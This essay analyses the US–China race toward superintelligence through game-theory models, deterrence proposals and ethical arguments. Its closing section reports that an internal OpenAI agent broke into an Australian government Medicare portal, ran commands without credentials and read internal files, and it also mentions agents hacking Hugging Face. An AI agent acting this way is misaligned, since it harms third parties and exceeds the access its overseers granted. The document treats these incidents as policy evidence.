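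Reactions in September 2026 show how differently the United States and China weigh the dangers of AI. After American researchers had spent a week warning that AI might kill everyone, China rejected what it saw as "fearmongering", according to *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times. In the columnist's view, Beijing was more immediately afraid of people using the technology to tear society apart. Yet The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks as the Americans. Two months later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, carried a warning that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China specialist Matt Sheehan called it the strongest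 language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, though the warning came with no proposal to slow down.

Several prominent Chinese scholars reject slowing down. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, put development first. sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ* quotes him as saying that limits should apply only to systems that might exceed their design or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a state-backed strategy institute, wanted safety standards and compulsory incident reports, much as in civil aviation. He thought scientific evidence and the market should set the pace, not appeals from powerful people with interests at stake. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* adds that the scholars favoured working with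 the United States on safety, and that the moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, believed AI had already begun to improve itself.

This gives some support to the case for an American lead. If influential people in China know that self-improvement has begun and still put development first, they are unlikely to stop because America does. But their views seem more like those of an ordinary industrial power than those of people who would accept any risk to beat America. They seem to want the technology, think they can manage the dangers, and suspect their competitors' motives. Many American officials hold much the same views.

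### What a lead would buy

Aschenbrenner argues that a lead can make AI safer. A country that is two years ahead when it reaches the dangerous stage can pause for six months to check whether its systems are under control, or give much of its computing power to safety research, and still be well ahead, whereas a country with a two-month lead can't. He also expects that a rival certain to lose would accept a deal to follow safety rules in return for keeping its independence and getting the peaceful benefits of AI.

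The real lead is nearer to the bad case than the good one. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei thinks American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models and rarely more than a few months ahead of each other. A six-month stop would use up all of a six-month lead and half of a twelve-month one. An American company that stops to do safety work may also lose its place to another American company long before a Chinese one catches up, so no single company can use the national lead unless its competitors stop as well.

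In November, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead Amodei estimates. So a company can trade time for safety, but this delay was voluntary and only one company made it. President Trump opposed slowing down because he did not want to lose the lead to China. Rendall and colleagues had already questioned Aschenbrenner's assumption that Washington would want to use its lead to improve safety. They are equally doubtful that China would wait quietly while America pulled away.

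Another reason a country might never use its lead to slow down for safety is that it may always want a larger lead first. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research institute GovAI, recounts in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that several people in Washington told her America needed to be further ahead before it could be comfortable slowing down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer, and the policies suggested that a larger lead was always better.

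### Does holding back hand over the lead?

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because if they slow by more, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pass them. This follows almost arithmetically if Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress, but it does to some extent, since a slower America would give Chinese developers less to copy.

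Qian examined several advantages that supposedly let China surge ahead during an American slowdown, and found them weaker than people in Washington believed:

- **Talent.** Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, and Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth of what the American laboratories pay.
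- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as America, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and no amount of power replaces missing chips.
- **Data.** Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the content of the web, so both countries train on much the same material. The specialised data that now matters more is an area where China's industry is young.

She concludes that none of these would turn a modest American slowdown into a Chinese lead. Amodei's warning still applies to a slowdown longer than the gap between the two countries.

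A country can also keep its lead without going faster. Anthropic, in a paper on two scenarios for 2028, argues that democracies already have a substantial advantage in computing power and mainly need to avoid giving it away. A country could follow this advice by guarding its laboratories and restricting chip exports. Better security would help against thieves from any country and has few drawbacks for anyone else. Export controls are harder on the rival and might encourage it to race, but they don't require the leader to skimp on its own tests. Someone who accepts all five premises could therefore reject racing and still favour both measures.

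### Favouring one's own citizens

Suppose an American government accepts that racing to build transformative AI would somewhat increase the danger to everyone, but would also make Americans more likely to end up dominant. Is it justified in racing because Americans are its own people?

National partiality is the view that a government may, or must, give its own citizens' interests extra weight. In everyday matters, almost everyone accepts some version of it. Citizens pay for their government, have to obey it, and have nobody else to run their hospitals. If Norway spends more on a Norwegian pensioner than on a poorer one in Malawi, most people do not think it wrongs the Malawian. Cosmopolitans, who hold that people have equal moral claims whatever their country, can also accept much of this, since they can argue that the world works better if each government looks after a particular group.

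A government may help its own citizens first, but that doesn't entitle it to endanger people in other countries for its citizens' benefit. It may build a sea wall for its own coast before paying for anyone else's, but not one that sends the flood into a neighboring country's towns, even if that wall would protect its own citizens slightly better. Racing to superintelligence is more like building the second wall if it raises the chance of a disaster that would cross borders.

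The United States has about 340 million of the world's 8.3 billion people, or roughly 4%. If a race adds one percentage point to the chance that everyone dies, the expected loss is about 83 million lives, nearly 80 million of them foreign. Even if the government counted each American as ten times as important as a foreigner, which is a strong form of partiality, foreigners would still make up 70% of the weighted loss. To leave them out of the decision, the government would have to give them almost no weight, and few defenders of national partiality would defend that.

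The usual justification is self-defence. A country that faces conquest may do things that would otherwise be wrong, including things that put others at risk. But self-defence is justified only if the threat is real, the response is necessary and proportionate, and harm to bystanders is limited. People in Kenya and Brazil have not threatened the United States, yet they would share fully in the risk. On present evidence, the threat is that China might win the race, and its government may not be racing. This could justify precautions, such as defences against AI-enabled attack and enough capability to deter one, but it is a much weaker justification for hurrying to build systems that nobody is sure how to control.

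Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang about where the defensive argument can lead. Recalling the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", the three feared that officials racing to build AI might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of it rather than fall behind. An individual may prefer death to life under a foreign tyranny, but an official who acts on that preference chooses for billions of people who were never asked. Many of them would rather live under the tyranny, or would not have lived under it anyway.

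Counting everyone's interests can also favour the advocates of an American lead. If a permanent dictatorship with superintelligence would rule Kenyans and Brazilians too, their interests are a reason to prevent it. In its best form, the advocates' argument is impartial, because it rests on the claim that everyone, including foreigners, would be better off if a democracy came first.

### The reversal test

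*Transhumanist Nationalism and AI Politics*, the LessWrong reply to Istvan, offers a simple way to separate the partial argument from the impartial one. It rewrites his plea for an exclusively American AI as if a Chinese patriot had made it. The patriot wants AI to belong only to China, hopes to share the nonmilitary benefits, as China has done with its innovations for much of this century, and asks readers to imagine the American National Security Agency, Israel or India having the technology. Most American readers would find this version alarming, and the reply argues that foreigners have the same reason to be alarmed by the original.

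The test works against anyone whose only reason for wanting their country to be first is that it is theirs. The Chinese speaker has the same reason, and the two countries can't both have exclusive possession. Both speakers can coherently want to win, as rival football supporters do, but "it's my country" gives people on the other side no reason to accept the result and people in third countries no reason to prefer either. The test also shows that the promise to share is a weak assurance, since readers who don't trust it from a Chinese patriot can hardly expect a Chinese reader to trust it from an American one.

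The objection does not work against a claim about institutions. Aschenbrenner says his worry about dictators isn't just that "our values are better". He believes in freedom and democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants a system that lets people find and correct mistakes. Stated without naming any country, his claim is that if anyone must have superintelligence first, it should be a country whose government can lose an election and whose courts can overrule it. A Chinese democrat could make the same claim, and so could a Brazilian who disliked both the American and Chinese governments.

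The institutional claim is better than the national one, but it has implications its defenders may not want. It applies only while the institutions work. An American who relied on it would have to withdraw it if a president began ignoring the courts or refused to leave office, and a country in that condition is a poor judge of whether it still qualifies. The claim also does not single out the United States, since Japan and Germany meet the same standard. If anything, it favours Amodei's coalition over a single national project, because a president who wanted to misuse the coalition's system would need other governments to cooperate.

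A Chinese official could also reply to Aschenbrenner that the first superintelligence should belong to a state that can control its AI companies. Beijing can impose requirements on every AI company in the country fairly quickly, whereas Washington relies more on voluntary commitments. The official's argument passes the reversal test too, because anyone could make it for any state with strong regulators. Choosing between the two arguments means deciding whether it is worse to have a government that cannot restrain its AI companies or one that nobody can restrain. A country weak in both respects would have little claim to go first under either argument.

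## Does a race between countries make everyone less safe?

A race could make the world more dangerous in two ways. Developers who fear coming second may put less effort into safety, and a country that is falling behind may attack the one in front. Researchers have studied the first danger mostly with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Their models are simple enough to work through by hand, so it is fairly easy to see what they leave out.

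### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could work without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster. If a team wins with a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster, which hurts the losers as much as the winner.

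A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 minus the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 would find a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. Call the leader's lead Δ, its safety level s, and the enmity e. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level at least Δ below the leader's. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the follower, and losing is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if

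s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e

The leader can take precautions up to Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, without tempting the follower to overtake. If the enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the enmity is 0.5 and the lead is the same, the safety level doubles to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. A leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity can be completely safe.

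Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are less careful when they know how their rivals are doing. Suppose neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, only that each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by about d. Winning is worth es more than losing, so the team gains esd. But it already had a half chance of winning, and in those cases its AI is now less safe, so it loses d/2. The gain and the loss are equal when s = 1/(2e).

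With an enmity of 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the same teams learn each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages one third, and the chance of disaster rises to 67%. The risk rises because teams that find out they are almost level give up nearly all their precautions. The gap widens if capabilities range up to 2 instead of 1, because the uninformed teams then take full precautions, while the informed ones still have a 42% chance of disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses the model, explains that with a higher maximum, teams usually give up a smaller share of their score to reach a given level of safety.

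More teams and more enmity between them also make the race more dangerous, particularly when taking risks matters more than skill, according to the abstract of *Racing to the precipice*. If no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, and capabilities range up to 1, five teams with full enmity would each choose a safety level of 0.2. So in an American race with China, the number of American companies matters too, because they can also lose to each other.

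A newer model seems to contradict the result about information. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), whose work is summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), study two firms that choose how fast to advance while both face the same danger of disaster. The firms can keep racing forever if the danger is low, but not if it is high. A slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose once, so they learn only how close the contest is from information about each other. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and respond, so they can also use that information to check that the other is still holding back. In practice, a rival may learn both things from the same test result.

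Firms also keep their best systems private for a while. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race in which rivals see a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay. During that delay, a country that slowed down would have to trust that its rival had slowed down too.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind the case for racing also count against it. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. If so, they argue, a country that tried to win the race would have to survive three dangers.

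The first danger is war. If China believed that an American project would leave it defenceless, it would have reason to attack before the project was finished. This risk would not arise if China had not noticed what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no race. America could try to hide the project, but spies and satellites would probably notice the data centres. China might also choose not to attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for either country to stop for safety work. Better secrecy could prevent Chinese spies from stealing the research and helping China keep pace, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

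The second danger is loss of control. An advantage would be decisive only if AI improved too fast for rivals to respond, and that speed would also leave developers the least time to learn to control it. A system able to defeat any army could also defeat its owner's. The third danger is that the few people in charge of the system could overpower the rest of their own country.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side wants to do whatever the other does, and both prefer mutual restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect even though both would prefer to cooperate. In Katzke and Futerman's example of a trust dilemma, each country gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone, and 0 if it holds back alone.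 A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q expects 10q from restraint and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so restraint is better if q is above one ninth, or about 11%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could work without perfect verification.

A rational government could still race. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. If the American government considers a Chinese victory as bad as extinction, it will accept the 10% risk to avoid the 20% risk. The choice depends heavily on how bad it considers each outcome. If China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, holding back carries an 18% chance of Chinese domination and a 2% chance of extinction, while going ahead carries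 a 10% chance of extinction. America should then hold back if extinction is more than 2.25 times as bad as domination.

The Manhattan Trap is most persuasive against people who fully accept both of its assumptions. An advocate of racing who expects superintelligence to bring a large but not decisive advantage can reply that China would have less reason to start a war over it. The paper also assumes that governments understand the danger as well as the advantage, but real officials might believe in the advantage, doubt the danger and race. A government that wanted to dominate others for its own sake might also prefer winning alone to mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman exclude this case by assuming that states mainly want security.

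Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of its risks, and racing alone to 3 because victory may not bring domination. They then say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only of strict dominance. With the revised payoffs, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Their case also needs the claim that one country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. They set aside the possibility that extinction would be much worse than losing the race, which would strengthen their case.

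### How bad would a catastrophe have to be?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a selfish state would prefer to pause. Two states each choose between racing and pausing, and four quantities decide which choice is better:

- **The capability gap** is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. At zero the two are level.
- **The winner's advantage, W,** runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
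- **The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C,** uses the same units and can be greater than 1. In the 2013 model, a disaster could never be worse than defeat by the most hated rival.
- **Technological uncertainty, σ,** blurs the connection between being ahead and winning.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a racing state has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, and that a pausing state has none. They base the 15% on surveys of researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 people, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Respondents to an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%, while median forecasts of extinction are around 5%. The 15% is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't measure the risk that racing adds, because respondents were estimating how advanced AI might turn out, not how much more dangerous a race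 would be than a careful project.

The example below simplifies the model, and its numbers are an illustration, not Roussel and colleagues' own. Two equal rivals each have a 50% chance of winning if they make the same choice. If only one races, it wins 90% of the time. A country can then expect:

- both pause: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − W)
- it races alone: 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15C) + 0.1 × (1 − W)
- it pauses alone: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × [0.85 × (1 − W) − 0.15C]
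- both race: 0.85 × [0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − W)] − 0.15C

With W = 1, these come to 0.5, 0.765 − 0.135C, 0.1 − 0.135C and 0.425 − 0.15C. If the rival pauses, pausing is better when

0.5 > 0.765 − 0.135C, or C > 0.265/0.135 ≈ 2

If the rival races, pausing is better when

0.1 − 0.135C > 0.425 − 0.15C, or C > 0.325/0.015 ≈ 22

So if C is below about 2, a country should race no matter what its rival does. If C is between about 2 and 22, it should do what its rival does. If C is above 22, it should pause even if its rival races. The table gives one value of C from each range.

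| With W = 1 | C = 1 | C = 10 | C = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.63 | −0.59 | −3.29 |
| It pauses alone | −0.04 | −1.25 | −3.95 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −1.08 | −4.08 |

With W = 0.5, the same steps give 0.065/0.135 ≈ 0.5 and 0.155/0.015 ≈ 10. A country that would lose less by coming second would pause with less fear of catastrophe.

The thresholds are far apart because pausing reduces the risk much less when the rival is racing. If the rival races, a country that pauses lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 13.5%, since the rival usually wins anyway. If the rival pauses, a country that also pauses lowers the chance from 13.5% to zero.

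C is easier to judge as a gamble. Suppose that W = 1 and that a government facing certain defeat can instead gamble between victory and catastrophe. If it would accept a risk of catastrophe of up to one in three, its C is 2. If it would accept no more than about 4%, its C is 22. An official who would accept up to a 10% risk of losing control has a C of 9, which is in the range where the best choice depends on the rival. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, contrast such double-digit risks with the limit set by Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, who would accept no more than three chances in a million that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. His limit implies a C above 300,000. Compton was also comparing catastrophe with defeat. Katzke and Futerman quote him as saying that it was better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than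 to risk the end of mankind.

In the middle range, a country's choice depends on how much it trusts its rival to pause, though greater fear of catastrophe can make up for weaker trust. With W = 1 and C = 3, it should pause only if it thinks the rival is at least 67% likely to do so. If C rises to 10, the threshold falls to 14%, close to the 11% in Katzke and Futerman's example.

### Four strategic worlds

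Roussel and colleagues describe four "worlds", or combinations of best choices. In Preemption, both states race even if they expect it to end badly, because each fears the other's victory more. This is most common when the two are nearly level. In Trust, both would rather pause together, but neither wants to pause alone. In Safe Harmony, both pause because a catastrophe would be so bad that racing isn't worth it. For equal rivals, these three worlds are the three ranges in the example.

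Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the follower races, happens only when the rivals are unequal. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the follower races because it has a chance to overtake. In one example, W is 1 and the leader would win 90% of the time if both made the same choice. When σ is 0.1, which Roussel and colleagues use for fairly low uncertainty, their formulas imply that racing alone raises the follower's chance of winning from 10% to 33%. If C is between about 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the follower races, and the chance of catastrophe is 5%, compared with 15% if both race.

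Greater uncertainty makes a pause easier. For equal rivals with W = 1, the formulas give the two thresholds as about 1.6 and 8.9 when σ is 0.1, and 0.8 and 2.2 when σ is 0.2. A state gains less from skipping precautions when luck is more likely to decide the result. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one state always wins, so σ works more like luck in determining the winner.

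The model also assumes that when both states observe a moratorium, one of them still wins and its superintelligence is perfectly safe. This is closer to a slow, successful joint effort at safety followed by a fair contest than to a ban on building superintelligence, under which neither state would win or lose. If careful development still carried a 5% risk, the thresholds in the simplified example with W = 1 would rise from about 2 and 22 to about 3 and 33. If careful development carried no risk and racing carried only 5%, they would be about 8 and 75. A government that thinks racing is only slightly dangerous therefore has to fear catastrophe very much before it will pause.

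Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control. They cite the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed; the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed that November; and the AI safety institutes that followed. They also cite President Biden's order requiring developers to share safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. This is rather weak evidence about C, because a government can found an institute without being willing to give up a lead. The work is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter and a later call to prohibit superintelligence.

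The paper acknowledges further simplifications. Each state chooses only once, the race ends when somebody wins, and nobody else can join. The model also treats each state as a single person, with no elections or competing companies. Based on the 2013 model, the paper predicts that extra players would make a pause harder. An American president who wanted to pause would have to restrain several companies before being able to offer China anything.

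### Would a country start a war to avoid losing?

Katzke and Futerman think that a country might try a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, using hackers or conventional weapons, hoping its rival would not respond with nuclear weapons. They cite a war game about AI races in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. However, players in a game risk nothing real, and those in a game about a race to transformative AI are asked to take the prize seriously from the start.

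Rendall and colleagues are less sure. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until quite late. An attack might fail to destroy the programme, and China and the United States seem unlikely to start a war with a nuclear power over computers that appear to be doing nothing harmful. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become much more likely if the other side's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. The danger of deliberate war may therefore be low for years and rise suddenly near the end of the race, when there is least time to negotiate.

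War could also begin by mistake. Nobody can count AI the way inspectors count missiles, and tests of what it can do are often inaccurate, so each side might think it would win a war. One might go into a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its command systems. Nuclear weapons may well survive an AI-assisted first strike, as Fearon argues, but leaders who doubted this could be tempted to fire early.

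A race would make such mistakes more likely by pushing armies to automate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI-assisted decisions could leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and that swarms of small autonomous weapons could do great damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch, and think that a weaker state losing ground might find such a system attractive. A race would also raise the stakes of the dispute over Taiwan, which could already lead to war, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

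### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using the threat of attack to prevent the race. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. Under MAIM, a country would not try to dominate others through AI because it would expect its rivals to disable the project. The threat would also discourage projects that might lose control of their AI, since losing control would harm rivals too.

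The methods get more severe by stages:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and learn what the project is doing.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil training runs or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks shut down data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the buildings.
5. The attacker threatens things unrelated to AI, and the conflict widens.

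Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the great powers are already in this position, because sabotage is much easier than defence. Nothing can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. To keep the stand-off stable, they propose that governments agree not to fortify data centres and build them far from cities. Governments would also make the stages of escalation clear in advance and let rivals inspect projects, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs chatbots. They do not expect the stand-off to last for decades.

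Deterrence needs a trigger that both sides recognise, and MAIM lacks an obvious one. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, which is hard to miss. A strike under MAIM has to come before the dangerous system exists, when the two sides may disagree about whether a training run is a bid for dominance or an ordinary new model. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining the thresholds, signalling intent and watching rival projects among the problems with no tidy technical solution.

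Rival projects would get harder to observe over time. Satellites can spot large data centres but not better algorithms, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect progress in algorithms and hardware to let developers eventually go beyond today's frontier without a single huge site. They conclude that MAIM could delay superintelligence but probably not prevent it permanently. If a country hid its best project, a rival might bomb the wrong data centre and risk nuclear war without stopping it. AI agents can also act on their own, as OpenAI's did when they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and a government could mistake such an act for an attack by another state.

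The milder forms of sabotage may not work. Even states at war have rarely done severe, targeted damage through cyberattacks, and a valuable AI project could use many of its own AI systems to find and fix security weaknesses. If spying and hacking fail, the only option left is a missile strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country under constant threat might train its AI to outmanoeuvre foreign enemies, which could teach it to seek power. But they do not reject deterrence, because it might buy time for safety research and negotiation, and they can't tell whether it carries a higher risk of nuclear war than a race does.

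MAIM also works only if every government takes the threat of attack seriously. A government that thinks superintelligence is decades away, or that its rival is bluffing, has no reason to hold back. Katzke and Futerman's argument fails with such a government too, because it relies on the same fear of attack to enforce an agreement to hold back.

### Could a large lead make a race safer?

Aschenbrenner argued that a country far enough ahead can use part of its lead to work on safety, and both formal models partly support him. In *Racing to the Precipice*, an informed leader takes more precautions as its lead grows. In the Subversion example from Roussel and colleagues, the leader pauses even though the follower is racing, and the chance of catastrophe is a third of what it would be if both raced. A world with one cautious country well ahead could therefore be safer than a world with two evenly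 matched countries.

However, neither model accounts for how a country gets its lead. If it gets ahead by skipping precautions, it has already taken risks by the time its lead allows it to be careful. Holding a rival back, for example with export controls on chips, may increase enmity as well as the lead. In the 2013 model, if the lead grew from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the leader's safety level would fall from 40% to 33%. Nobody has measured how much enmity export controls create, so we can't tell from the model whether this would happen.

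The lead also has to be secure, and the leader has to know that it is. A government that believes its rival is close behind will act on that belief even if it is wrong. Current estimates of the American lead differ enough that officials can choose the one that frightens them most, and a rival could steal a model and wipe out much of the lead without the leader noticing.

Advocates of speed also argue that researchers may need powerful AI systems to learn how to make powerful AI safe, both as objects of study and as assistants, so slower development might delay the safety work by just as much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that speed leaves less time at each stage. If a country develops AI twice as fast, its researchers have half as long to study and use each generation before the next one replaces it. Safety tests are also of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping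 when its system fails one. Some of the work, such as passing laws or persuading a rival not to start a war, can't go much faster however good the AI becomes.

The leading country could make a race less dangerous, without slowing down or increasing its lead, by sharing what it learns about safety. No state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Similarly, an American laboratory could publish a method for keeping AI under control, provided the method did not also make Chinese systems much more capable.

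## By what right could one country decide for the rest of the world?

Suppose one country wins the race to superintelligence, nobody starts a war, the AI does what its makers intended, and the winning government treats foreigners kindly. People in other countries could still complain that the winner gambled with their lives without asking them, and that they now live under a power they can't check. Both complaints hold even though the outcome was good. A man who points a revolver with one bullet in it at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger has wronged him, even if the gun doesn't fire and the neighbour never finds out.

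A country could also commit one of these wrongs without the other. Its project could be perfectly safe and still give it unchecked power. Or it could publish a dangerous model for anyone to run, which would put everyone at risk without giving the country power over them.

### Risks that nobody agreed to

A rule against putting people at risk without their consent would forbid driving, flying and cooking with gas in a block of flats. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a more practical rule, under which a risk to someone is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians put up with danger from traffic partly because they also ride in cars and buses, and because lorries bring their food. In a national race to superintelligence, by contrast, Kenyans would share the danger with Americans but would have no claim on the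 benefits and no project of their own that endangered Americans in return. A binding promise to share the benefits would help, though Kenyans would still have had no part in deciding how much danger to accept for them.

Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Medieval lawyers took an early version from Roman law, that what touches all must be approved by all. The principle explains why a town shouldn't decide alone to empty its sewers into a river that another town drinks from. If superintelligence could kill everyone, then under this principle everyone should have a say in whether to build it, and Americans are only about 4% of the world's population.

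Critics object that almost every choice affects somebody. Robert Nozick imagined a woman with four suitors. Her choice of husband matters a great deal to all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on it. Defenders usually reply that only serious effects count, or only effects on things people have a right to. The suitors have no right to marry her, whereas everyone has a right not to be killed, so the example does little to weaken the principle here.

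Robert Goodin raised a more technical problem in 2007. Who is affected depends on what the voters decide, so nobody can draw up the list of voters until after the vote. He concluded that everyone whom any option might affect should get a vote, which means nearly everybody on nearly every question. Giving that many people a vote would be absurd for a town's parking rules, but it is about right for superintelligence, which could affect everyone.

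Deciding how large a say people should have is harder. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had a veto, and each independently had a 95% chance of agreeing to a project, the chance of unanimous agreement would be about one in 20,000. A single government could also stop the rest of the world from getting AI that might cure diseases. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey would instead give people influence in proportion to what they have at stake. This avoids the deadlock, but a majority could then accept the danger on behalf of people who object to it, so even a fair vote isn't the same as consent. Some of the governments voting for their people have also never faced a real election, and nobody can ask future generations what they want.

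A defender of national decisions might prefer a narrower rule, under which a state owes a vote only to the people it coerces. The American government makes laws for Americans and not for Kenyans, so it would owe Kenyans no vote on its AI policy, as long as the project doesn't give America power over Kenya. But anyone who wants America to be first so that it can shape the world is proposing that it coerce foreigners, or at least be able to, so the narrower rule supports the foreigners' claim too.

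States already accept some legal protection against harm from their neighbours, though it is weaker than a vote on what those neighbours do. In the 1930s, the American government complained about sulphur fumes drifting into Washington State from a Canadian smelter. In 1941 a tribunal ruled that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another, and Canada paid damages. The rule is useful when the harm leaves survivors who can claim compensation.

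### An American agent in an Australian portal

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into an Australian government website. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*, the agent was looking up government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. There it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other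 files, and created a small test file.

The harm was slight. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the information it did reach included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. But neither Australians nor American voters had agreed to let an American company's unreleased agent onto the Australian government's computers.

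OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard after nine days. The government told the public on 24 September. In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

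Australia could take the portal offline, investigate, and question OpenAI's executives in public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese could complain to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that his government expressed its "extreme concern". But Australia could not make OpenAI report the breach sooner. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify victims, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

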